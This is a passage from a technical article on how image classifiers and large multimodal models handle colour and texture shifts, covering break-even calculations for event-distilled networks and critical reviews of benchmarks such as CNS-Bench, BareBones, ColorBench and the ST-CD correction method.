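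Kihara and colleagues retrained the ordinary network and the event-distilled student for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation. The student's loss of clean accuracy grew from 4.2 to 5.1 points. It still did better than the ordinary network on rotated hues and sketches, but no longer resisted adversarial attacks better. In other convolutional architectures, the loss of clean accuracy ranged from 3.1 points for ConvNeXt to 13.1 for VGG-16. The nine ResNet-34s all used the same random seed, so small differences in the table may not hold with other seeds.

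### When a loss in colour is worth a gain in greyscale

Suppose a fraction p of a camera's images are greyscale and the rest are in colour. With the figures above, the overall accuracies in percent are

ordinary network = 73.90(1 − p) + 62.45p
event-distilled student = 69.70(1 − p) + 64.64p.

They are equal when the loss in colour balances the gain in greyscale:

4.20(1 − p) = 2.19p
p = 4.20 / (4.20 + 2.19) = 0.657.

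The event-distilled student is therefore more accurate overall than the ordinary network only if more than about 66% of the images are greyscale. If 12% are, as in the collection of wolf pictures from a zoo camera, the ordinary network gets 72.5% right and the student 69.1%. If 80% are, the student gets 65.7% right and the ordinary network 64.7%.

The calculation uses greyscale copies of ImageNet photographs as a rough substitute for infrared images, and it assumes that the same objects appear by day and by night. Night images often have more noise, and the student had no advantage on noisy images.

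The break-even point is sensitive to small errors in the measured gain. If the true gain in greyscale were 1.19 points instead of 2.19, the student would need 78% greyscale images to break even. If the gain were 3.19 points, the student would need 57%.

Mistakes may also matter more at night, for example when nobody else is watching. If a night-time mistake costs w times as much as a daytime one, the break-even point becomes

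p = 4.20 / (4.20 + 2.19w).

With w = 3, it falls to 39%.

On rotated hues, the student is about 4.5 points ahead without the unrotated images in the average, so it breaks even when a little under half of the images have rotated hues. A better ordinary network can make a specialised one much harder to justify. With the stronger training recipe, the student's lead shrinks to 1.8 points and it is 5.1 points behind on clean images, so 74% of the images would need rotated hues for it to break even.

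The adversarially trained network has no break-even point, because it is worse than the ordinary one in both colour and greyscale. The student of the greyscale teacher is better in both, so on these figures it is the best of the three alternatives to ordinary training at any value of p.

If the camera signals when it switches to infrared, the system can instead run one network on colour images and another on infrared ones, so the night network's weakness on colour images doesn't matter. This takes more storage and a second round of testing, but it may be easier than finding one network that does well in both conditions.

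### Testing at several strengths

Which of two networks handles a shift better can depend on how strong the shift is, so a test at only one strength can miss part of the result. Kihara and colleagues' event-distilled student handled light pixelation better than the ordinary network, but did worse when the pixels became large enough to break up the edges.

Averages can hide the same kind of reversal. Suppose network A scores 90%, 88%, 80%, 60% and 30% as the images become more distorted, and network B scores 80%, 76%, 72%, 66% and 54%. Both average 69.6%, but A is better for a camera with mild colour errors, and B is better for one that sometimes produces very poor images.

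In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found such reversals among real models. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with 14 kinds of change, including snow, fog, cartoon style and painting style. For each class and change, they trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights. Scaling up these adjustments strengthens the change, so a scene can go from light to heavy snow while its layout stays similar.

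The benchmark has about 32,000 images at each of six levels of change, including the unaltered level. Strong changes sometimes destroyed the object, so a wrong answer would be due to the generated image rather than the model being tested. The researchers therefore removed images that no longer resembled the intended class or the original picture. In a human check, about 1% of the remaining images did not show the right class.

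The study tested more than 40 classifiers. A plain vision transformer did better than the other architectures under a mild painting style but worse under a strong one. Higher accuracy on ordinary images did not always mean greater robustness. ConvNeXt was more accurate on these images than DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, but less robust on average across the 14 changes.

Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest shift strength at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulated gradually under snow. Under cartoon style, many occurred at about the same strength, possibly because the networks began to label the images "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. Average accuracy would not reveal such a sudden change, and an engineer needs to know whether it falls within the range of shifts the camera will produce.

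The pictures are synthetic, and the generator may introduce unintended changes, such as different lighting or a different background when it adds snow. Most of the benchmark's changes also go beyond colour or texture. The benchmark is better evidence for testing at several shift strengths than for choosing a model for a particular camera.

Simple colour shifts are easier to vary in strength. A tester can rotate the hue in steps, or mix each image with its greyscale copy in different proportions. The shifts should go slightly beyond what the camera is likely to produce, so that the tester can see how close the network is to failing.

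### Recording the results

Overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on a few classes falls sharply, for example with strong colour jitter. Training for shape carries a similar risk. *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) found that a higher shape bias often led to more errors among fine-grained classes, which may differ mainly in texture. The usual cue-conflict test can't detect these errors because it has only 16 broad categories.

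Accuracy scores for the worst classes are reliable only if each class has enough test images. With 50 images of a class and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so some classes will score badly by chance. The tester can use half of the images to find the worst classes and the other half to measure accuracy on them. Repeating both steps after training is worthwhile because the new network may fail on different classes.

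The form below is a starting point for testing a network that has to handle changes in colour and texture. The tester fills in both numbers in each cell, ideally as averages over several training runs, and adds any other shifts the camera produces. The noise, blur and compression rows are included to detect side effects, since training that helps with colour may make the network worse at something else.

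| Test images | Strengths | Accuracy before / after training (%) | Five worst classes before / after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | | |
| Less colour | 50% and 100% greyscale | | |
| Rotated hue | 15°, 30°, 60°, 120° and 180° | | |
| Wrong white balance | Slightly and strongly warm, slightly and strongly cool | | |
| Smoothed texture | Weak, medium and strong bilateral filter | | |
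| Noise | Five levels | | |
| Blur | Five levels | | |
| JPEG compression | Five levels | | |
| Real night images from the camera | As recorded | | |

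## Testing shape and texture preference in large multimodal models

A large multimodal model passes its vision encoder's vectors through a connector, a small network that converts them into input for the language model. Results from image classifiers may therefore not apply to the full model. The full model may not share its encoder's preference for shape or texture, and a more robust encoder may not make its answers more robust. Robust training also often lowers accuracy on clean images, and this loss may be larger or smaller in the full model than in the encoder. Researchers have studied the shape or texture preference in some detail, but there is much less evidence on how robust training affects the full model's robustness and clean accuracy.

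### Scoring a model that answers in text

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) ran the cue-conflict test on 23 large multimodal models, using two tasks.

In the question-answering task, the prompt contains the question "Which option best describes the image?", the 16 categories as lettered options, and an instruction to reply with only the letter. Some models reply "H. cat" or write a sentence instead. A program extracts the letter where it can and otherwise counts the answer as wrong. Four of the 23 models followed the format too poorly to receive a score.

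In the captioning task, the model is prompted to write a short description of the image. A text-embedding model turns the caption and the 16 category names into vectors, and the category closest to the caption counts as the answer. This always produces a category, even if the caption mentions none, so a separate language model also lists the categories each caption mentions.

The researchers report the shape bias along with what they call accuracy, the share of images on which the model named either the shape or the texture. LLaVA v1.5 13B, an openly available model, had an accuracy of 80.3% and a shape bias of 64.1%, so it named the shape on 51% of the images and the texture on 29%.

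In question answering, the models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, except for one model at 47.9%. People score 96%, an ordinary ResNet-50 about 22%, and CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in many of these models, about 60%. Models that could do both tasks averaged 61.6% in question answering and 63.9% in captioning, so the task made little difference. Larger language models did not consistently score higher.

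The model at 47.9% was GPT-4V, which OpenAI released in 2023. It refused to answer about a tenth of the questions, but refusals aren't counted in the shape bias. Its captions were a bigger problem, because 60.4% of them mentioned none of the categories and the embedding model still assigned each of them to one. Excluding those captions raised its shape bias in captioning from 53.6% to 62.9%, so vague captions explain much of its low captioning score, but not its low score in question answering.

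All of these models date from 2023 and early 2024, and there appear to be no published cue-conflict scores for models released in 2026. The test images also have the faults that Kim and colleagues described, such as textures that contain pieces of shape. These faults matter less in comparisons between a model and its own encoder, because both receive the same images.

### How much comes from the encoder

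Gavrikov and colleagues tested the encoders of 11 models on their own. They compared the vector for each image with the vectors for the 16 category names and took the most similar category as the encoder's answer. The full model's shape bias minus its encoder's ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points, but only four of the 11 differences were statistically significant. The table shows those four, with all figures in percentages. The shape and texture shares are calculated from the published accuracy and shape bias.

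| Model | Shape bias, encoder / full model | Named the shape, encoder / full model | Named the texture, encoder / full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 66.4 / 73.8 | 57.6 / 53.3 | 29.1 / 18.9 |
| LLaVA v1.5 13B | 59.8 / 64.1 | 50.1 / 51.4 | 33.7 / 28.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 59.8 / 56.0 | 50.1 / 41.3 | 33.7 / 32.5 |
| Emu2-Chat | 62.5 / 52.9 | 53.8 / 39.7 | 32.3 / 35.4 |

InstructBLIP had the highest shape bias of all the models in question answering, but it named the shape less often than its encoder did. Its shape bias rose because it named the texture far less often. Only LLaVA v1.5 13B named the shape more often than its encoder, and by just over one point. The language model can therefore change the shape bias without making the system better at recognising shapes.

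The encoder's score also depends on how the tester words the categories. Emu2-Chat's encoder had a shape bias of 62.5% with bare category names and 65.6% with an average of 80 phrasings, so a difference of two or three points between an encoder and a full model may be due to wording alone.

Gavrikov and colleagues also calculated error consistency, which measures whether two models name the shape correctly on the same images. The highest value was 78.7%, for InstructBLIP and its encoder, and they concluded that at least 20% of decisions differ. But error consistency is a kappa, so it counts only agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement for this pair is about 50%, so a kappa of 0.787 means that the two were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the images. InstructBLIP therefore follows its encoder more closely than 78.7% agreement would mean.

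### How CLIP comes to prefer shape

If most of the preference comes from the encoder, it matters how the encoder acquired it. Captions may teach a model to use shape: OpenCLIP encoders also preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS, and a CLIP transformer lost only slightly more accuracy than people did in the suppression test. The architecture evidently matters as well, because Gavrikov and colleagues found that a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only about 21%, slightly less than an ordinary ResNet-50.

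Further training can also undo the preference for shape. Fine-tuning a CLIP transformer on ImageNet lowered its shape bias from 59.8% to 32.1%, although it named either the shape or the texture almost as often as before. A team that fine-tunes an encoder on its own labelled images should therefore remeasure the encoder's shape bias afterwards.

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed the preference through training. They took saved copies of one OpenCLIP vision transformer, from its random starting weights to epoch 65, and measured four things:

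- accuracy on CIFAR-100
- the relative loss of that accuracy when they added noise
- texture bias on cue-conflict images
- how well changes in the encoder's vectors matched people's ratings of image quality.

Accuracy rose throughout training, but texture bias, sensitivity to noise and the match with human quality ratings all peaked early and then declined. Early in training, the worse a distorted picture looked to people, the more the vectors tended to change, but this relationship weakened later. The researchers conclude that CLIP first learns surface detail and then moves towards more abstract, shape-based features.

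Texture bias and noise sensitivity had a correlation of 0.62 during training, which the researchers see as a sign of a shared mechanism. But two quantities that both decline during the same run will correlate even if neither affects the other. The study also followed only one model, and the test allowed only two answers, the shape or the texture. The study is good evidence that texture bias can fade without any special images, but not that reduced texture bias made the encoder resist noise.

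Islam and colleagues found that convolutional networks learn shape early. This is compatible with the gradual loss of texture bias, because a network can encode shape and still classify by texture.

### Where one of the cues is lost

An encoder's vectors for an image of a cat with elephant skin may contain evidence for both animals, but the model has to give a single answer. Gavrikov and colleagues looked for the point at which evidence for the animal the model doesn't choose is lost. In three models that reliably answered with a letter, they converted the scores for the letters into probabilities. Nearly all of the probability went to one option, so a model that answered "cat" gave "elephant" a probability close to zero.

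High confidence is weak evidence that the model has discarded a cue, because converting scores into probabilities exaggerates differences. If "cat" scores 5 points more than "elephant", and no other option comes close, "cat" gets a probability of 0.993. The second-ranked option is more informative, because "elephant" should usually come second if the model has kept evidence for it. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second option did not match the conflicting cue in 70.7% of cases, and only 17.7% of the top-two pairs contained both the shape and the texture.

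The researchers conclude that the encoder passes on both cues and that the language model suppresses one of them. The second-place result fits this, but the same result would appear if the encoder already heavily favoured one cue. Checking which category the encoder itself ranks second on the same images would help distinguish between these explanations.

LLaVA's training has two stages. The first adjusts only the connector, and the second also trains the language model to follow instructions. Gavrikov and colleagues compared a copy of LLaVA v1.5 7B from each stage. The share of captions that mentioned exactly one category rose from 54.1% after the first stage to 73.8% after the second, while the shape bias stayed at about 61%. The second stage seems to have made captions more likely to reflect a single cue, without much changing how often that cue was shape rather than texture.

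*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) used probes (small classifiers that test what information is present at a given point in a model) on the encoder's output, the connector's output and the response. It found that visual information transfers poorly to the response. A model can therefore give a wrong answer about something its encoder has represented correctly. Retraining the encoder may then target the wrong part of the model.

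### Steering with prompts

Users can ask a large multimodal model for the shape or the texture, which they cannot do with a classifier. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same sentence with "texture" in place of "shape". Asking for the texture usually changed the answers more than asking for the shape, and accuracy hardly changed.

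They then had a language model search for better prompts. It proposed a prompt, received the resulting accuracy and shape bias, and tried again. With these prompts, the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1, an open model, ranged from 49% to 72%. It was 68.3% with the neutral question, so the prompts lowered shape bias by at most about 19 points and raised it by at most about four. The search used the test images, so the best prompts may work less well on other images. The researchers present the search as a proof of concept.

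People are also hard to steer in this way. The participants whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore the shape still had a shape bias of roughly 70%. Prompts had even less effect when Gavrikov and colleagues tested models on images that combined the coarse structure of one greyscale photograph with the fine detail of another. With different prompts, the share of decisions that followed the coarse structure ranged from 32.9% to 38.6% in InternVL-Chat 1.1 and from 48.7% to 54.5% in LLaVA-NeXT 7B.

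Altering the image changed shape bias far more than altering the prompt did. Heavy noise raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias to 89.5%, and shuffling small squares of the image lowered it to 8.4%. Both changes also reduced accuracy.

For an operator worried about texture shifts, a prompt that mentions shape is easy to try, but the gain is likely to be small. These experiments measured only which cue the model's answer matched, not whether such a prompt reduces mistakes on ordinary photographs with disrupted texture.

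### Naming objects from silhouettes

Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, tested newer models on a harder task. They removed the texture altogether and asked 26 models to name objects from their silhouettes. The images came from five existing datasets and a new one, WTP-Bench, which has 1,160 Pokémon characters. The test works as follows:

1. Take the outline of the largest object from an existing hand-made or digital mask.
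2. Fill the object with white and everything else with black.
3. Crop the picture and shrink its longer side to at most 200 pixels.
4. Ask the model for the object's name and accept only an exact match.

The table gives the average accuracy of 16 open models in percent.

| Dataset | Full colour | Silhouettes | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinObject5K (combs, wires and other thin objects) | 47.5 | 46.5 | 0.98 |
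| PASCAL VOC (20 everyday classes) | 64.2 | 44.9 | 0.70 |
| DIS5K (objects with intricate outlines) | 39.8 | 26.3 | 0.66 |
| WTP-Bench (Pokémon) | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet-S (100 classes) | 41.4 | 6.2 | 0.15 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 10.5 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

Baranwal and colleagues call the drop a "Texture Bias Cliff" and describe it as universal, but the test doesn't show that texture is the missing cue, because a silhouette also lacks colour, shading, background and every contour inside the object. A fire extinguisher without its hose, label and handle is a white lozenge, and many bird species have almost the same outline. The test does show that these models need more than an outline to name many objects. The researchers suggest adding intermediate conditions such as edge maps, and note that the 200-pixel limit may have caused some of the errors.

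The scoring is also strict, since a model that answers "crow" for an American crow gets no credit. This and the larger number of classes may partly explain why these results look so much worse than GPT-4o's near-human score on Lonnqvist and colleagues' fragmented outlines.

The commercial models, all from 2025 or earlier, differed widely in how far their WTP-Bench scores fell between full-colour images and silhouettes. GPT-4.1 fell from 79.0% to 49.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.2% to 23.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell less, from 65.1% to 53.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed, going from 27.6% to 27.4%.

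According to Baranwal and colleagues, dedicated fans recognise about 70% of first-generation Pokémon silhouettes but about 10% or fewer of later ones. GPT-4.1 did somewhat worse than fans on the first generation (58.2%) but much better on the eighth (38.5%). For both people and models, recognition seems to depend heavily on how often they have encountered a character.

In the Pokémon test, 79.2% of the open models' wrong answers were first-generation Pokémon, which make up 19.6% of the test. On silhouettes from ImageNet-S, the models answered "afghan hound" more than 17,800 times. A model that can't recognise an object may therefore give a common, plausible name instead of an obviously strange one.

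The paper's conclusion that larger models are no better needs caution. It is based on silhouettes from WTP-Bench, on which open models with between 1 and 26 billion parameters all scored about 5% or less. But these models averaged only 4.8% even in full colour, so the test was too hard for them and reveals little about the effect of size.

The scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also inconsistent. The paper reports 53.1% on silhouettes overall, but 33.6% on the first generation and 18.4% on the eighth. The six generations in between would have to average about 64%, although the paper reports that scores decline from the first generation to the eighth. The differences between datasets are more reliable than any single model's score.

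### Corruptions that change shape or texture

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) alters ordinary test images in 40 ways, instead of using unusual pictures such as cue-conflict images and silhouettes. It measures how well models can still answer questions about the altered images, covering 34 abilities from recognising parts of objects to logical reasoning.

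The table gives accuracy in percent on a smaller version of the benchmark, with 50 questions for each ability. The texture changes include edge detection and sharpening. The shape changes divide the image into regions and distort some of them separately.

| Images | Average of 11 models | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65.0 | 70.5 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| Blur | 55.1 | 53.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
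| Texture changes | 56.7 | 61.3 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Noise | 58.0 | 63.9 | 66.9 | 71.1 |
| Shape changes | 59.3 | 60.7 | 71.9 | 71.6 |
| Colour changes | 63.2 | 68.4 | 77.1 | 77.4 |

Texture changes lowered average accuracy by 8.3 points and shape changes by 5.7, though GPT-4o lost slightly more from shape changes. This ranking is only a rough guide to what the models rely on, partly because edge detection removes much more than texture. Qiu and colleagues also set the strongest level of many corruptions at the point where people can still recognise the image, so two corruptions at that level may not destroy equal amounts of useful information.

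The average includes MiniGPT-4, an early model that scored 27.7% on unaltered images and slightly more on corrupted ones, so it was probably close to guessing. Including it makes the average losses a little smaller than they are for models that can do the task.

### Correcting for shape and texture at inference

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, argue that corruptions push a model towards two kinds of mistake. If a dog's picture is damaged, the model may answer "bear", which has similar fur, or "wolf", which has a similar outline. Their method, ST-CD, tries to cancel both errors while the model is answering, with no retraining:

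1. The model processes the original picture, an edge map of it and a jigsaw version with its pieces rearranged. The edge map keeps mostly shape, and the jigsaw keeps mostly texture.
2. The model scores the possible answers for all three pictures.
3. The program lowers the scores of answers that the edge map or the jigsaw supports strongly on its own. The correction gets more weight when the scores for that version are more informative, which the program judges by their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread.

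In a simplified version with equal weights, the corrected score is

z = z_original + (z_original − z_edge) + (z_original − z_jigsaw).

Suppose "dog" scores 2.0 on the original image, 1.0 on the edge map and 1.0 on the jigsaw. In the same order, "bear" scores 2.2, 1.0 and 2.0, and "wolf" scores 1.8, 2.0 and 1.0. "Bear" has the highest score on the original. After the correction, "dog" has 4.0, "bear" 3.6 and "wolf" 2.4, so the answer becomes "dog". The correction works here because each wrong answer scores high on only one of the two altered versions.

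Qiu and colleagues tested ST-CD with LLaVA on pictures of ten ImageNet classes, using pairs of corruptions such as noise with blur. The table shows average accuracy over eight pairs. Like ST-CD, the other methods correct the model's scores by comparing them with a second set of scores. VCD, for example, gets that set from a noisy copy of the picture.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 45.5 |
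| ICD | 53.8 |
| VCD | 54.3 |
| LCD | 55.3 |
| VACoDe | 55.5 |
| ST-CD | 57.3 |

ST-CD improved accuracy by 11.8 points, but VCD improved it by 8.8 without separating shape from texture. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from comparing the picture with an altered copy, whatever the alteration. The separation may account for the last two or three points. ST-CD had the best result on six of the eight pairs.

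The pattern was similar for other kinds of damage. When parts of the picture were covered, ST-CD raised accuracy from 81.7% to 95.3%, compared with 94.7% for LCD. When the picture was compressed, ST-CD raised accuracy from 62.7% to 75.5%, compared with 75.2% for LCD. Qiu and colleagues ran most experiments once, with a fixed random seed, but ST-CD's accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points in five repeated runs on single corruptions.

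ST-CD took 0.56 seconds per image on two graphics cards, about 1.5 times as long as VCD. That is fast enough for a person asking questions, but a system that monitors many cameras might need more hardware. The three models in the timing test (LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL) are several years old, and newer models may benefit less from it.

The division into shape and texture is less clear than the method's name implies. Qiu and colleagues treat a combination of noise and blur as damaging both shape and texture, but Jiang and colleagues used blur to remove texture. The test also includes switched colour channels and negatives, which belong to neither group.

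*SDCD* (2026) attributes some of the objects that multimodal models invent to the vision encoder. According to the paper, encoders often add up local texture cues as if the image were a bag of patches, which BagNet does by design, and the model then infers an object that isn't there. If this explanation is right, a texture shift could make a multimodal model report extra objects as well as miss real ones.

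### Replacing the vision encoder

Researchers can also train a more robust encoder and put it into the multimodal model, instead of correcting the scores and leaving the encoder unchanged. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) both put encoders trained to resist adversarial attacks into LLaVA and compared the captions as the images became more corrupted.

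In one example from the 2026 paper, three versions of LLaVA with different robust encoders captioned a picture distorted by glass blur, which mimics frosted glass. At the weakest of five strengths, all three described a table with a vase of flowers. At the third, two of them described a room and no longer mentioned the vase. Their captions were wrong but still fluent and plausible, so the tester should check captions against the picture. One picture chosen as an illustration can't show how often this happens.

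No published study appears to have put an encoder trained with altered colours or disrupted texture into a large multimodal model and tested the model on colour or texture shifts. It is therefore unknown whether the benefits found in classifiers carry over, or what the drawbacks would be. The results for adversarial training are a poor substitute, because in Kihara and colleagues' comparison it made a classifier less accurate on greyscale images.

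The closest evidence comes from *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), which changes the training of the multimodal model itself by adding a task that denoises its internal visual representations. The researchers tested two models, LLaVA with a CLIP encoder and Qwen-2.5-VL, on 11 benchmarks with noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. The new training improved both models on every benchmark and under every kind of corruption. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, LLaVA's accuracy under the strongest corruption rose by 3.0 to 3.3 points.

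The score on MME, one of the 11 benchmarks, fell slightly on clean images but rose under all the corruptions. Training can therefore make a multimodal model more robust without a large loss on clean images, though the test did not isolate colour or texture.

A small drop in accuracy under corruption can also be misleading. *Response Wide Shut?* found that the effects of noise, blur and snow did not carry through to the response, so the response appeared to be the most robust part of the model. This is probably because less visual information reaches the response in the first place. If a model answers "a car" mostly because cars are common in street scenes, blurring the car will not change the answer. Tests should therefore measure accuracy on clean images as well as the drop, and include images in which the most likely guess is wrong.

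A proper test of a retrained encoder would compare at least three versions of the same multimodal model. One keeps the original encoder, one has an encoder trained further on ordinary images, and one has an encoder trained for the same time with altered colours or textures. All three need the same further training of the connector, because a language model adjusted to the old vectors may misread the new ones. The share of the benefit that carries over is then

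transfer = gain of the full model / gain of the encoder,

where each gain is the difference in accuracy on shifted images between the specially trained version and the one trained on ordinary images. If the encoder improves by 10 points and the full model by 4, the transfer is 0.4. The same ratio, calculated from the losses on clean images, shows how much of the cost carries over. The clean images need questions about materials and surface patterns, such as whether a jacket is wool or leather, because an encoder trained to ignore texture could do well on object names and still fail on those.

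## Testing how large multimodal models handle changed colours

If someone paints a red van green, a large multimodal model should change its answer to "What colour is the van?" but not to "How many vans are there?" The first question tests whether the model can name or reason about colour, and the second tests whether it is robust to a colour shift. A model that ignored colour would fail the first question but could do well on the second, and one that names every colour correctly might still miscount the vans once they are green.

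Training a classifier to ignore colour can severely reduce its accuracy on classes that depend on colour, because it performs the same task on every image. A multimodal model can be asked different questions, so it could in principle use colour for some and ignore it for others.

### Colour questions and recoloured pictures

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured both abilities in 32 models, using 11 tasks. Ten of the tasks are multiple-choice questions about colour. Some are simple, such as naming an object's colour or finding the object of a given colour. Others ask the model to estimate how much of the picture a colour covers, count the objects of one colour, find camouflaged animals, judge colour illusions, or read numbers hidden among coloured dots.

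The eleventh task measures robustness with 493 pictures and questions whose answers don't depend on colour. A segmentation model finds the objects in each picture, and a program then recolours one of three regions:

- the whole picture
- the object that the question asks about
- the largest region that has nothing to do with the question.

Each region gets hue shifts of 90°, 180° and 270°, which makes nine altered copies. A red strawberry turns yellow-green, cyan or purple. People then remove changes that look unnatural or are hardly visible. A hue shift has no effect on white, grey or black, so the test can't measure how models handle a white van that has turned green.

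A picture counts as a success only if the model answers correctly for the original and every copy:

robustness = pictures with all versions correct / all pictures.

This score is strict. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of ten versions correctly would score 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A wrong answer on the original also counts as a failure, so the score mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that recolouring changed 40% of the answers. The score also combines the three regions, so it can't separate errors caused by the object's new colour from those caused by the background's.

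The score also cannot show improvement, although irrelevant colours sometimes help. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025), giving shapes random colours made GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V better at counting them, possibly because the shapes were easier to tell apart, but made ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B much worse.

The table shows some of the ColorBench results in percent. "Colour questions" is the overall accuracy on the ten colour tasks.

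| Model | Colour questions | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 32.6 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 44.7 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 51.9 | 80.3 |
| InternVL2.5 1B | 38.3 | 52.3 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 45.2 | 69.8 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 48.8 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 57.4 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.4 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 59.6 | 73.6 |

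Larger models generally did better. Total size had a rank correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on colour questions and 0.74 with robustness. InternVL2 was one of the exceptions, as its 76B version was less robust (68.6%) than its 40B version (78.7%). The size of the language model mattered more than that of the vision encoder, but most of these models have encoders of similar size, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a larger encoder would do.

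Three people answered a sample of the colour questions and beat all 32 models on each of the nine tasks they tried. When counting objects of a given colour, they scored 81.3%, while the best model scored 50.5%. Liang and colleagues separately tested o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, which beat the human scores on three tasks but scored only 45.6% on counting. There is no human score for robustness.

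### Greyscale pictures and step-by-step reasoning

When Liang and colleagues converted the pictures for the colour questions to greyscale, accuracy fell on most tasks, so the models use colour. But most models improved on illusions and camouflaged animals, because colour makes those pictures misleading.

On two tasks, counting the colours in a picture and reading hidden numbers, about half of the models improved in greyscale and half got worse. Liang and colleagues suggest that some models find the answer in other ways. For counting colours, guessing is a simpler explanation. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models scored between 16.7% and 33.3% on the colour images, and guessing among four options would give 25%. If they were already guessing in colour, greyscale would not make the task harder for them.

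Under the standard prompt, the models had to reply with only a letter. Asking GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason step by step before answering raised their accuracy on colour questions by 4.5 and 4.2 points, respectively. This reasoning helped both models read hidden numbers but made them worse at illusions, where they tended to focus on the misleading surroundings.

Reasoning also raised robustness, by 2.9 points for Gemini and 23.7 for GPT-4o. Liang and colleagues think reasoning makes the models more confident in correct answers. The robustness score doesn't show whether GPT-4o became less sensitive to colour or just answered more of the original questions correctly.

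### Is there a trade-off?

In a rough check using ColorBench's separate scores for colour questions and robustness to recolouring, the models that were better at colour questions were nearly always more robust as well. The two scores have a rank correlation of about 0.93 across the 30 open models. The correlation is still about 0.88 among the nine models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the relationship.

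GPT-4o is the main exception. Without step-by-step reasoning, it ranked second of the 32 models on colour questions but third from last on robustness. Including it and Gemini lowers the correlation to about 0.77.

This doesn't show that training a multimodal model to ignore colour wouldn't hurt its performance. Both scores tend to rise with general ability, and the models differ in their data, encoders and language models. Researchers found the loss in classifiers by training the same network with and without altered colours, but ColorBench has no such pair of models.

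No published study appears to have tested whether a multimodal model gets worse at identifying colours because of robustness to colour changes itself or because of the questions used in training. An experiment could train two copies of the same model on recoloured pictures. One copy would get only questions that don't depend on colour. The other would also get colour questions with updated answers, so that the answer to "What colour is the van?" is "green" once the van is green. If only the first copy became worse at identifying colours, the cause would be the choice of questions rather than robustness itself. I expect some difference between the two copies.

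### Seeing a colour or remembering it

A model can answer "yellow" when asked about a banana from memory, without using the picture's colours. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, looked for this kind of memory in five vision encoders. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, converted them to greyscale and evened out the brightness. They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output to predict the typical colour, and tested it on kinds of object it had not trained on.

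All five encoders beat the 14% accuracy of always choosing the most common colour. With the base-sized DINOv2 encoder, accuracy was 77.0% on colour pictures and 43.8% on the grey ones. Larger versions of DINOv2 did better on both.

The grey pictures might still have contained traces of the original colours, for example in their shading. Chen and colleagues checked this with pairs of pictures in which one copy had an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry. After they converted the pictures to greyscale, the encoders' output still predicted the typical colour but not the unusual one. The colour information therefore seems to come from the kind of object, though texture and material may contribute.

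The experiment shows that the encoder contains the information, but not that a language model uses it. It is still a good reason to include objects in unusual colours in any test of colour naming, because a model may correctly answer that a banana is yellow using what it learned about bananas in training rather than the image.

### Names for plain colours

Plain patches of colour contain no object, so a model cannot rely on memory of an object's usual colour. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on such patches. On 111 clear examples of the basic colours, the models agreed with people's names 83% to 100% of the time. On a wider set of 330 patches, which included dull and in-between colours, they agreed with two computational models of human naming 64% to 83% of the time.

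The researchers then showed each model 957 colour patches and asked it to name each one 100 times. All the models shared 21 names, which made up about two thirds of the answers. GLM-4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 also used "light blue" and "dark blue". Qwen2.5 had a larger vocabulary but was less consistent. GLM-4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one patch all 100 times, and Qwen2.5 had two.

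Colour is the only thing in these pictures, so the answer should change with it, and the results don't measure robustness. They do affect how to score a robustness test. If a model calls a jacket "blue" in one picture and "light blue" in the next, the cause may be its loose use of colour names rather than the shift. A tester should decide in advance which names count as the same, and ask about the unaltered picture several times.

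### Colour-blindness plates

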